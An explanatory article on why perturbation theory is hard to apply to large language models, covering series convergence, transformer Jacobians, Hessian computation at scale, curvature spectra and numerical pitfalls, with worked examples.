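# Why perturbation theory is hard to apply to large language models

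## What perturbation theory needs, and what it would predict about a language model

Perturbation theory is a family of methods for approximating the answer to a hard problem by starting from a nearby problem with a known answer and adding corrections. Astronomers developed it to calculate the orbits of the Moon and the planets. Two bodies orbiting each other with nothing else nearby follow exact ellipses. A third body distorts those ellipses, but if its pull is weak, astronomers can calculate the distortion term by term.

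A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. People often make small changes to these models and their inputs, such as rewording a prompt, adding a vector to the model's internal state, adjusting some of its weights (the numbers set during training), or dropping documents from the training data. Perturbation theory ought to be the tool for predicting what such changes do, and for some of them it works well. It is hard to apply in general because the models have billions of weights, they respond non-linearly, and nobody can yet say what most of their internal numbers represent.

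### The parts of a perturbation series

The usual form is a power series in a small parameter ε, which measures the size of the change:

x(ε) = x₀ + a₁ε + a₂ε² + …

Here x₀ is the solution to the unperturbed problem, where ε = 0, and it must already be known. The coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on determine the corrections, and we must be able to compute them. Keeping only x₀ + a₁ε gives the first-order, or linear, estimate. The first few terms must also be close to the true answer over some range of ε.

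UConn's physics lecture notes *Perturbation methods* (2025) work through the equation x⁵ − 16x + 1 = 0, which has no small parameter, so they introduce one by replacing the 1 with ε. At ε = 0 the equation factorises, and its roots are 0, ±2 and ±2i. For the root near 2, substituting a power series in ε for x and matching powers of ε gives 2 − ε/64 − 5ε²/16384 to second order. Setting ε back to 1 gives 1.98407, and the true root is 1.98406.

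If ε multiplies x⁵ instead, setting ε = 0 leaves −16x + 1 = 0, which has a single root, 1/16. The other four roots go to infinity as ε shrinks, roughly as ε^(−1/4), so a series around 1/16 will never find them. Rutgers' *Perturbation Theory* (2017), course notes that follow a textbook by Bender and Orszag, defines a problem as regular if the perturbed solution has the same general character as the unperturbed one and a convergent power series in ε describes it. By that definition the earlier version of the quintic is regular, while this one is singular. Substituting x = ε^(−1/4)·y turns it into y⁵ − 16y + ε^(1/4) = 0, which is regular in the new small parameter, ε^(1/4), and keeps all five roots. So whether perturbation theory works can depend on the choice of variables.

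Even a regular perturbation series may converge only when the perturbation is small enough. Rutgers gives the example x³ − 3x² + 2x + ε, which has roots 0, 1 and 2 at ε = 0. The series for the root near 0 converges only while ε stays below about 0.385 in size, because at that size the root can collide with the root that starts at 1. Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the first-order estimate is accurate. In practice the more useful number is the radius of validity, the largest change for which that estimate stays within a stated error.

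### Two candidate tokens

The smallest case that bears on a language model has two candidate tokens, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The model gives each a score, its logit. The logit margin, m, is the gap between the two highest logits; with only two candidates, let m be the first token's logit minus the second's, so that it can be negative. The probability of the first token is then the logistic function of m:

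p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

At m = 0 the two tokens are equally likely, so p is 0.5. The slope there is 1/4, so the first-order estimate after a shift of m is 0.5 + m/4. The next two nonzero terms of the series are −m³/48 and m⁵/480.

| Shift in m | First order | To third order | To fifth order | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.599 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.167 | 2.3 | 0.982 |

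For the small shift, the linear estimate is already good. For the large one, it gives an impossible probability of 1.5, and adding more terms makes the estimate worse. Cook explains in *Logistic counterexamples* that although the logistic function is smooth for real m, it becomes infinite at certain complex values of m, the nearest of which are a distance π from zero. The series converges only within that distance, and 4 is outside it. The radius of validity is much smaller than π. The linear estimate gives p to within a percentage point only for shifts up to about 0.8.

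The error also depends on the starting point. Suppose the model starts at m = 4, where the first token has probability 0.982, and a change reduces the margin to zero. The slope at m = 4 is only 0.018, so the linear estimate of the new probability is 0.911, but the actual probability is 0.5. A linear estimate made where the curve is flat badly understates the effect of a change large enough to leave the flat part.

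The margin m itself is easy to predict in all of these cases, because a shift of 4 moves it by exactly 4. But the identity of the top token changes only when m crosses zero, so its derivative is either zero or undefined. We can avoid this problem by predicting the margin and then checking its sign.

### What a transformer computes

In a real model, the margin is the result of a long calculation. Almost all large language models use a design called the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for building them. The sizes below are for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and come from the course notes *Transformers*.

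GPT-3 first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of 12,288 numbers. The residual stream starts as this vector, and every layer adds its output to it. Each of the 96 layers makes two additions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes them as follows.

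- The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. It compares the current token's vector with those of the tokens up to and including it, converts the comparison scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of those vectors, after a matrix has transformed them.
- The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

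Modern models also normalise the vector before each block, commonly by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function, the many-token version of the logistic function above, turns these logits into probabilities. A program then picks the top token or draws one at random, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for the next token.

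Much of this is linear. The additions and matrix multiplications pass a small change along in exact proportion. The attention weights, the function inside the feed-forward block and the normalisation are non-linear, and the final choice of a token is discontinuous.

### Why predict what one could run

This is ordinary arithmetic that anyone with the weights can do. For one prompt and one change, running the altered model is better than predicting its output, because it gives the exact answer and usually takes less effort. Prediction is worthwhile only when running the altered model is impossible or far too slow.

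One case is an input that nobody has tried. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes a trusted slow network and a fast network trained on the same task. The aim is to use an explanation of why the two networks agree on familiar inputs to estimate what the slow network would output on an unfamiliar one, without running the slow network.

Prediction could also help with rare events, which are hard to find by running the model. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that if a billion people ran AI agents, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per run would still happen often. Finding one instance by plain sampling would take about a billion runs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two alternatives on small transformers. One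 searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's logits and extrapolates into its tail. Both beat plain sampling, but running the model on inputs found by search worked better than predicting by extrapolation.

Prediction has beaten sampling in networks simpler than language models. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, which alternate matrices with non-linear functions and have no attention. They described the activations at each layer by a series around a Gaussian distribution and carried that description forward to the output without running any samples. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, this method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning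 seven orders of magnitude, and its advantage in estimating an event's probability grew as the event became rarer. However, these networks had random weights, which makes them very different from a trained transformer.

Perturbation theory can also estimate the effects of changes that would take too much compute to test directly. To measure what one training document did to a model, one would have to delete the document, retrain from scratch and compare the results, as Zhong (2026) notes in *Sensitivity analysis, influence functions*. A Taylor expansion can estimate the difference without retraining. Other changes are too numerous to test one by one. GPT-3's residual stream holds about 1.2 million values per token across its 96 layers, so testing each separately would take about 1.2 million runs, but one gradient calculation can estimate the effect of changing each value.

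### Setting up a prediction

Anyone making such a prediction has to decide what to change, what to measure, and what to expand around.

The change can be to the prompt, an activation (an internal value the model computes as it processes the prompt), the weights, or the training data. Activations and weights are continuous, so they can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A prompt can only change in discrete steps, because there is no word a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". One can make a training example count slightly more, but the effect on the model then depends on the whole training run.

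Even when a linear estimate works well for a frozen model, it is no guide to what the same small weight change does if training continues. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) tested a finished seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on a task called Countdown. Where a weight change altered the model's top token, the first-order estimate of the logits gave the same new token 89.7% of the time. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) changed a model's weights by 10⁻⁵ partway through training. After 200 more steps, 35.7% of the top predictions differed from those of an unaltered copy. The experiment deliberately used a moment when the model was especially sensitive, so this result is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

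The quantity to measure can be a logit, the loss (the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually came next), or a behaviour such as answering correctly. One of these can change while another barely does. In the same mid-training experiment, the loss on held-out text stayed close to that of the unaltered copy, so measuring only the loss would have shown almost no effect. Internal measurements can also mislead, because a large internal change may leave the answer the same. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) points out that two rewordings of a question can both displace the model's activations a long way while only one changes the answer. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) notes that two corruptions of a text can change the output by similar amounts while disrupting different components inside the model.

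Most work expands around the trained model itself, running it on the original input, recording everything, and treating that record as x₀. This starting case has no formula and is "solved" only in the sense that a computer has evaluated it, but the prediction is about the model one has. A first-order approximation can be accurate here. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that when a single token's vector was changed slightly, the resulting disturbance in the middle layers scaled as the 0.993 power of the size of the initial change, where exact proportionality would give 1. At the smallest sizes, rounding error in the 16-bit arithmetic dominated, so a change can also be too small for the method.

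The alternative is to start from an idealised network that theorists can solve with pen and paper. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin start from infinitely wide networks and add corrections in the ratio of depth to width. This is much closer to what a physicist means by perturbation theory, because x₀ is an actual solution. But such results typically describe an average over networks with random weights, and may not hold for the particular network that a company has trained and released.

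### Where the requirements fail

In high dimensions, a perturbation expansion has too many coefficients to write down, though each one exists and is easy to define. In GPT-3, about 151 million first derivatives link one token's vector before a layer to the same token's vector after it, and there are far more second-order terms.

Non-linearity shrinks the range in which the coefficients are useful, without changing the coefficients themselves. In the two-token example, a single logistic curve limited the linear estimate to a shift of about 0.8. A transformer passes a change through dozens of layers, each with several non-linear steps, and the resulting limit depends on the prompt and on the direction and size of the change.

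Limited interpretability, meaning that people understand little of the model's internals, is a different kind of problem because better computation does not obviously fix it. Researchers can read out every parameter and activation in a model, but, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) puts it, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation." The singular quintic became tractable once somebody found the right variable, but researchers have not agreed on the right variables for a language model. The leading candidates are features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that researchers take to represent concepts.

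There may also be no suitable quantity to predict. In any run, an AI agent either deletes important data or does not, and a perturbative expansion needs a quantity that varies smoothly. The probability that the agent will eventually delete the data, given the text so far, does vary by degrees. But Yang and colleagues calculate that for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, computing such a probability exactly over just ten tokens would mean summing over some 10⁴⁷ possible continuations. In practice, researchers substitute a score that is easier to compute, and predict the score instead of the probability. For a behaviour like deception, there is not even an agreed yes-or-no test.

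## Computing the derivatives when there are billions of parameters

The coefficients of a perturbation series are derivatives, and for a language model some take far more work to compute than others. Computing every first derivative of one number, such as the loss, takes about as much work as running the model a few times. Computing second derivatives along one chosen direction takes a few times more work than that. The complete set of second derivatives of a large model is too big to compute or store.

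### Why a gradient costs only a few forward passes

A model's output comes from a long chain of simple operations, each with a known derivative. Automatic differentiation software applies the chain rule to these operations one by one, so the derivatives it computes are exact apart from rounding. There are two ways to run the software.

Forward-mode automatic differentiation starts with a chosen change to the weights or inputs and computes the resulting rates of change alongside the ordinary values. One pass gives the first-order effect of that change on every output. This effect is the product of the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights or inputs, and the vector describing the change.

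Reverse mode first runs the model and stores the intermediate values. It then works backwards from one output to the weights, computing the derivative of that output with respect to each intermediate value. One backward pass gives the output's gradient, meaning its derivatives with respect to all the weights.

A network of two layers with one weight each, a and b, turns an input of 1 into the output ab. If the correct output is 1 and the loss is L = ½(ab − 1)², then at a = 2 and b = 1 the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is ab − 1 = 1. Multiplying this by b gives the derivative for a, which is 1, and multiplying it by a gives the derivative for b, which is 2. Forward mode needs one pass per weight to get the same gradient, (1, 2), so it takes two passes here and would take seven billion for a network with seven billion weights.

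A backward pass takes a small, roughly fixed multiple of the compute of a forward pass, however many weights the model has, because each operation in the forward pass needs only a fixed amount of extra work on the way back. For a weight matrix, the forward pass does one multiplication and the backward pass does two of the same size, one to get the derivatives for the matrix's input and one for its weights, so a gradient takes about as much compute as three forward passes. *Finding Approximate Local Minima Faster than Gradient Descent* (2016) gives the general result that if a function of d inputs takes N operations, its gradient takes time proportional to N + d. The main drawback is memory, since the software has to keep the intermediate values or recompute them.

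Reverse mode also needs a separate backward pass for each output, so forward mode is the better choice for following one change to many outputs. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for attention. Let S be the comparison scores, P the attention weights, V the vectors that attention mixes, and O = PV the result, with dots for rates of change. Then

Ȯ = PV̇ + (P ⊙ Ṡ)V − a ⊙ O

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and a is, for each token, the average of Ṡ weighted by P. The first term comes from changes in the vectors and the second from changes in the scores. The third is there because the attention weights must still sum to one. Suppose a token attends equally to the values 1 and 3, so its output is 2, and the second score rises by 0.2. The second term is 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.3, the third is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the predicted rise is 0.1. The true rise is 0.0997.

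### The full Hessian is too large to store

At 2 bytes per number, the gradient for a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 GB, the same as the model itself. The second derivatives of the loss, which measure its curvature, form the Hessian, a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights. It would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and take up about 98 exabytes, or 98 billion gigabytes. Because the matrix is symmetric, only about half of it needs to be stored, but that is still about 49 exabytes. There are about 3.4 × 10²⁹ third derivatives.

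Computing the full Hessian would also take too long. The procedure in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) builds it one column at a time, with a separate calculation for each weight. At one second per column, the Hessian of a model with seven billion weights would take about 220 years.

For the two-weight network, the Hessian has rows (1, 3) and (3, 4). The 1 is the curvature when only a changes, the 4 is the curvature when only b changes, and the 3 is the interaction between a and b.

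### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

Most uses of the Hessian only require multiplying it by a direction. Barak Pearlmutter published an exact way to do this in 1994. If θ stands for the weights and v for the direction, the Hessian-vector product is, in the form that *The EM algorithm and the Laplace Approximation* (2014) uses,

Hv = ∂/∂α ∇L(θ + αv), at α = 0

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes how to compute it. A forward-mode pass gives the slope of the loss along v, which is a single number, and reverse mode then finds the gradient of that number. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) describes how to get the same product from two nested reverse-mode steps. In the two-weight example with v = (1, 0), the slope is b(ab − 1), and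 its gradient is (b², 2ab − 1) = (1, 3), the first column of H.

According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, multiplying the Hessian by a vector v takes about 12 times as much computation as evaluating the function. For layers arranged in a chain, *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (2026) shows that the time grows only in proportion to the number of layers. A faster, approximate method shifts the weights by εv and −εv for a small ε, computes the gradient at both points, and divides the difference by 2ε. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) applied this method to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model spread over eight GPUs, where each product took about 22 seconds.

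This is enough to predict the effect of one known change to second order. Suppose both weights in the example rise by 0.1. The first-order estimate of the rise in loss is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The second-order term is half of 0.1² times the sum of all four entries of H, or 0.055, so the estimate becomes 0.355. The true rise is 0.358. Third derivatives along a single direction are also practical to compute. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the slope, curvature and third derivative along a direction each take about one automatic-differentiation pass.

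### Summarising the curvature

Several methods use these products to study a matrix that is too large to write down. They mostly describe its spectrum, the list of its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along an eigenvector, a direction that the matrix stretches or flips without turning.

| Method | What it returns | What it costs | What it discards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hessian-vector product | The change in the gradient along one direction | About two gradients, or 12 function evaluations | All other directions |
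| Random trace estimate | The sum of the eigenvalues | One product per random direction | How the curvature is distributed |
| Lanczos | An approximate spectrum | One product per step, plus storage for the vectors | Individual eigenvalues in crowded or very small parts of the spectrum |
| Power iteration | The largest singular value and its direction | Two Jacobian products per step | The rest of the singular values |
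| K-FAC | Curvature in a form one can store and invert | Two small matrices per weight matrix | Interactions between layers, and much of the detail within each |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC with better curvature along each direction | K-FAC plus another pass over the data | Interactions between layers, and some detail within each |

The trace of H, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, can be estimated by filling a vector v with random +1s and −1s and computing vᵀHv. In the two-weight example, (1, 1) gives 11 and (1, −1) gives −1. Their average, 5, is the exact trace, but either value alone would be badly wrong. Large positive and negative eigenvalues also cancel in the sum, so a small trace does not mean that the loss is flat.

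Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and rescales it, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. On the example Hessian, starting from (1, 0), successive estimates of the largest eigenvalue are 1, 5.5 and 5.85, and the true value is 5.854. A Jacobian is generally not symmetric, so each step needs a forward-mode product followed by a reverse-mode one. This finds the largest singular value, which is the most that the Jacobian can stretch any small change. The method converges slowly when the largest singular values are close together. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, used a version that finds several such directions at once. Their version took roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, and they tested the resulting steering vectors on Qwen3-14B.

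Lanczos starts similarly but uses every vector it produces. After each multiplication, it subtracts the new vector's components along earlier vectors and rescales what remains. The coefficients from m steps fill a small m × m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of the Hessian. *WinQ* (2026) describes the usual version for language models, stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which starts from random ±1 vectors and combines the results into an estimate of the whole spectrum. Each value it returns represents a group of true eigenvalues, with a weight for the group's size. In the two-weight example, two Lanczos steps recover both eigenvalues, 5.854 and −0.854.

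K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the matrix small enough to store by keeping a separate block for each layer and approximating each block with two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the exact block has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two smaller matrices have 34 million in total. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one again. Granziol and Juarev note that researchers have used EK-FAC to estimate the influence of training examples on models with tens of billions of parameters.

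Both usually approximate the Gauss-Newton matrix rather than the Hessian. This matrix includes the curvature of the loss function but treats the network as linear in its weights, so it never has negative eigenvalues. For the two-weight network, its rows are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and its eigenvalues are 5 and 0, so the Hessian's negative eigenvalue is lost. Treating the two layers as separate blocks then replaces both 2s with zeros.

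### Rounding errors and faulty second derivatives

Finite differences subtract two nearly equal gradients, so rounding can erase the difference between them. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only about eight binary digits. In the two-weight example with a step of 0.001, it rounds both 2.001 and 1.999 to 2, so the two gradients are identical and the estimated interaction between a and b is 0 instead of 3. A step of 0.1 gives 2.97, but in a real network a large step also adds error from higher derivatives.

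Granziol and Juarev calculate that the best step is around 10⁻³ to 10⁻² in 32-bit arithmetic, with errors near 10⁻⁵, and around 10⁻¹ in bfloat16, with errors near 10⁻². They also varied the step on Pythia-160M, a small open model. A few large eigenvalues stood out for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻² they no longer stood out, and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. To detect this failure, researchers can repeat the calculation with several step sizes and look for a range where the answer barely changes.

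That range can shift as models grow. A step of length ε in a random direction moves each of P weights by about ε/√P. For Pythia-160M, the step that failed, 10⁻⁵, moves each weight by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. A larger model needs a longer step to move each weight as far.

Automatic differentiation avoids this subtraction, but the code for fast attention may not support differentiating twice. FlashAttention, a widely used program, computes exact attention in small tiles and never stores the full table of attention weights. Its backward pass is written by hand, and Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) point out in *FlashBoB* that it provides no way to differentiate through that pass. The failure is sometimes obvious, as in the PyTorch forum thread *RuntimeError*, where a user trying to compute a GPT model's Hessian got an error message saying that the derivative of this backward pass was not implemented.

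Falling back on plain attention takes a lot of memory. Givans and colleagues tested one attention layer of GPT-2 Small on a GPU with 80 GB, and standard PyTorch ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens. At that length, with their batch of four texts and 12 attention heads, storing one 32-bit number for every pair of tokens takes about 13 GB, and the calculation needs several such tables. Their program recomputes the tables tile by tile and passes only two numbers per token between its two stages. It computed exact second derivatives at 262,144 tokens.

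Other failures produce a wrong number without raising an error. PyTorch's *Double Backward with Custom Functions* cautions that a function that supports one backward pass may not support two. Suppose the code for the two-weight network saves the value ab − 1 = 1 as a plain number. The gradient is still correct, but a second differentiation treats that number as a constant and returns a Hessian with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The result is symmetric and looks plausible, but comparing it with a finite difference of the gradients would expose the mistake.

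Something like this may have happened in the LessWrong post's tests of RWKV-7, a non-transformer language model. The first derivatives were fine, but the second and third were about 1,000 times larger than expected. The post's author suspects the model's custom code, but has not tested this.

### Hessians of real language models

Only coarse measurements exist for the largest models. *HessFormer* (2025) ran Lanczos on the Hessian of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and reported that nobody had published a full spectrum for a model above seven billion parameters. Granziol and Juarev then studied OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and found some extremely large negative eigenvalues, which they took as a sign that the model had not memorised the test text.

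That result is tentative, as they acknowledge. They used only ten Lanczos steps. As a rule of thumb, m steps can resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, so ten steps can resolve them down to about one hundredth. They also perturbed the weights by a total of 10⁻⁴ in a random direction, which moves each of the 120 billion weights by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each weight moved less than in the failed Pythia run, so rounding could have distorted the spectrum, though they saw no obvious sign of it.

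The most detailed spectrum comes from a much smaller model, in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026). Meterez, Nair and colleagues trained transformers with 168 million weights on three billion tokens and ran 1,200 Lanczos steps at several points in training. Without correction, the method lost accuracy after about 100 steps, so they kept every vector and repeatedly removed any overlap between them. Storing the vectors took about 750 GB per checkpoint, spread across 16 H100 GPUs. A seven-billion-weight model would need about 34 terabytes.

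In models trained with small and medium batches, the spectrum had a head of large eigenvalues followed by a long tail. The head had about as many eigenvalues as the vocabulary had tokens (8,192), and its eigenvectors lay mostly in the unembedding matrix. The head disappeared at the largest batch size. In the tail of the Gauss-Newton matrix's spectrum, the eigenvalues were roughly inversely proportional to their rank, and the eigenvectors were spread across all layer types.

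The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, so the loss curved downwards in some directions even at the end of training. After rescaling the weights as the Adam optimiser does, Meterez and colleagues found that the largest negative eigenvalues in the large-batch models were much larger in magnitude than the largest positive ones. The eigenvectors for these negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in the first matrix of the feed-forward blocks. They hypothesise that neurons that almost never activate are responsible. Negative eigenvalues also make it harder to invert the Hessian, which is necessary for predictions about training data.

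K-FAC and EK-FAC both assume that layers do not interact. Granziol and Juarev tested this assumption by multiplying the Hessian by a random direction, then repeating the calculation for each layer with the direction's components in all other layers set to zero.

| Model | Average relative error | Average cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters, general text | 0.94 | 0.31 |
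| DeepSeek Coder, 1.3 billion, fine-tuned on code | 1.21 | 0.004 |

Predicting zero every time would give a relative error of 1, so an approximation that ignores the other layers was close to useless for these directions. Some of the disagreement may be rounding noise, because both products came from finite differences. The test also used the true Hessian, and K-FAC may do better as an approximation to the Gauss-Newton matrix. Still, the result is strong evidence against using a layer-by-layer approximation to predict the second-order effect of a change spread across the whole model.

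### Why the number of dimensions still matters

Even if testing any one direction takes little compute, it is still hard to know which directions to test. A model with seven billion weights has seven billion independent directions and endless combinations of them. Random sampling is unlikely to find the dangerous ones. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 along one direction and zero along all the others. The average curvature along a random direction would then be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the loss would look flat in almost any sample. Power iteration would find the high-curvature direction quickly, but only for the loss on one set of texts, because a different prompt or output has different derivatives.

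Interactions are even harder to compute, because k changes form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. In the two-weight example, raising a alone by 0.1 adds 0.105 to the loss and raising b alone adds 0.220. Raising both adds 0.358, so the interaction accounts for 0.033. The roughly 1.2 million residual-stream values per token in GPT-3 form about 7 × 10¹¹ pairs. For one combination of changes, a single Hessian-vector product gives the total of the pairwise effects, but it does not show which pairs are responsible or which untested combinations would interact strongly.

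Computing the derivatives would be much easier if curvature were concentrated in a few directions, and there is some evidence that it is. The head that Meterez and colleagues found contains about 0.005% of the eigenvalues. Earlier studies of image classifiers, which they cite, also found a small group of outliers, about one per class. Work cited in *Chaos in reason* found that changes to the residual stream become confined to fewer and fewer directions in later layers. If a seven-billion-weight model had a head of 8,192 eigenvectors, storing them would take about 115 terabytes, compared with 98 exabytes for all the second derivatives, and would be enough to estimate the interaction between any two weights.

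But the tail may be too large to ignore. When eigenvalues fall in inverse proportion to rank, those ranked from one million to ten million add up to about as much curvature as those ranked from 100,000 to one million. Meterez and colleagues also used the gradient to estimate how much of the remaining loss lay along each eigenvector of the Gauss-Newton matrix. In the part of the tail they could resolve, this amount fell only as the 0.1 to 0.2 power of rank, so a tenfold increase in rank reduced it by about 20% to 40%. The head might be enough to find the changes that raise the loss most sharply, but a change spread over millions of weights could get much of its second-order effect from the tail.

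## Following a small change through the layers

To predict how a change at one layer affects the output, we have to carry it through every later layer. If a small change δ to the residual stream enters a layer, the change that leaves is, to first order, Jδ, where J is the layer's Jacobian at the current input. After 32 layers, the predicted change is J₃₂ … J₂J₁δ. One forward-mode pass computes this product for a given δ without forming the matrices. We still write out the Jacobians of a layer's individual parts because they show which changes the layer amplifies, which it removes, and where the linear estimate is likely to break down.

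### Attention

An attention head gives token i the output Σⱼ PᵢⱼWxⱼ. Here xⱼ is the vector of token j, W is a fixed matrix, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight that token i puts on token j. If the vectors change slightly, the forward-mode rule given earlier splits the change in the output into two sums:

Σⱼ (δPᵢⱼ)Wxⱼ + Σⱼ PᵢⱼWδxⱼ

The first sum is the routing term, the effect of attention shifting between tokens. The second is the carrying term, the effect of the tokens having different contents while attention stays fixed. The carrying term is linear in the change.

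The routing term is harder because the weights depend on the vectors. The score between tokens i and j is xⱼᵀBxᵢ, where B is another fixed matrix. When both vectors change, the score changes by xⱼᵀBδxᵢ + δxⱼᵀBxᵢ, plus a product of the two changes that a first-order estimate drops. The softmax then raises the weights whose scores rose by more than the average and lowers the others.

In the previous section's example, a token attended equally to the values 1 and 3, and the second score rose by 0.2. The routing term was 0.1. If the second value also rises from 3 to 3.2, the carrying term adds another 0.1, so the predicted rise in the output is 0.2. The true rise is 0.2096. Most of the gap is a second-order effect, because the extra attention goes to a value that has also risen.

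*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) gives the full derivative. A change δxᵢ in token i's own vector contributes WCBδxᵢ to the routing term, where C is the attention-weighted covariance of the vectors that the token attends to. A small change in the attention scores can move the output a long way if those vectors are spread out, but it makes no difference if they are all the same, because C is then zero.

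C is also zero when a token puts all its attention on a single token. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek checked how often this happens in a 1.5-billion-parameter model by measuring the entropy of the attention weights, which is zero in that case. Across heads and layers, the entropy was between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum, so the routing term stayed active.

Jaca and colleagues also argue that the carrying term cannot amplify a change by more than W does, because the attention weights sum to one. This limit holds for the largest change to any single token, but the total change across a text can exceed it. Suppose W leaves vectors as they are and 100 tokens all attend entirely to the first one. Moving the first token's vector by a length of 1 then moves all 100 outputs by 1, so the combined change has length √100, or 10. A token that many others attend to can therefore spread a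 change widely without any non-linearity.

### The feed-forward block, normalisation and the residual connection

Many recent models use a gated feed-forward block. It multiplies the vector x by two matrices to get g = W_gate x and u = W_up x, passes g through a smooth function called SiLU, multiplies the result by u entry by entry, and applies a third matrix, W_down. SiLU(g) is g times the logistic function of g, so it is close to zero for very negative g and close to g for large positive g. The Jacobian is

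J = W_down [diag(SiLU(g)) W_up + diag(u ⊙ SiLU′(g)) W_gate]

where diag(·) puts a vector's entries on the diagonal of a matrix. The first part gives the effect of a change in u with the gate held still, and the second gives the effect of moving the gate.

A hidden unit with g = 1 and u = 2 outputs 1.462. If both g and u rise by 0.1, the linear estimate is a rise of 0.259, of which 0.073 comes from u and 0.186 from g. The true rise is 0.271. The error is larger when the gate starts closed. At g = −8 and u = 2, the linear estimate for raising g by 10 is a drop of 0.05, but the gate opens and the output rises by 3.5.

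RMSNorm, the normalisation in many of the same models, divides a vector x by S, the root mean square of its entries, and then scales each entry by a learned factor. Leaving that factor out, its Jacobian is

J = (1/S)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

The bracket removes the part of a change that points along x, and dividing by S rescales the rest. For x = (3, 4), S is 3.54. Adding (0.3, 0.4) only lengthens x, so the output stays the same. Adding (−0.4, 0.3), which is perpendicular to x and has length 0.5, does change the output. The predicted change is 0.1414, and the actual change is 0.1409. LayerNorm, the older method, behaves the same way after subtracting the mean.

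Jaca and colleagues describe normalisation as the part of the network that counteracts stretching. The formula supports this when S is above 1, but when S is below 1, normalisation enlarges any perpendicular change. This enlargement grows without limit as x approaches zero, unless the program adds a small constant to the denominator.

The residual connection adds a block's output to its input, so the Jacobian of the whole step is I + J_F, where J_F is the Jacobian of normalisation and block together. How much a small change δ grows depends on the direction of the block's response to it as well as the size of that response. If the response is half as long as δ, the resulting change is 1.5 times as long as δ when the two point the same way, about 1.12 times when they are perpendicular, and 0.5 times when they point in opposite directions.

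The identity part also preserves the radial change that normalisation removes from the block's input, and that change can matter later. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), a change adds (0.3, 0.4), and the first block adds (1, 0) with or without the change. Without the change, the stream is now (4, 4), and (0.3, 0.4) no longer points along it. The next normalisation lets through the part of the change perpendicular to (4, 4), which is (−0.05, 0.05), so the second block can respond to it.

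### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A small constant for a whole model would be useful. If the logits have Lipschitz constant L and the logit margin is m, no input change in any direction can alter the top token if it is shorter than m/(√2·L). With a margin of 1 and L = 10, that distance is about 0.07.

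The softmax does not amplify small changes. Its Jacobian is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1/2 under every p-norm, a family of distance measures that includes ordinary length, so the probabilities change by at most half as much as the scores. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1. With two equally likely tokens, for example, raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 moves each probability by about 0.05.

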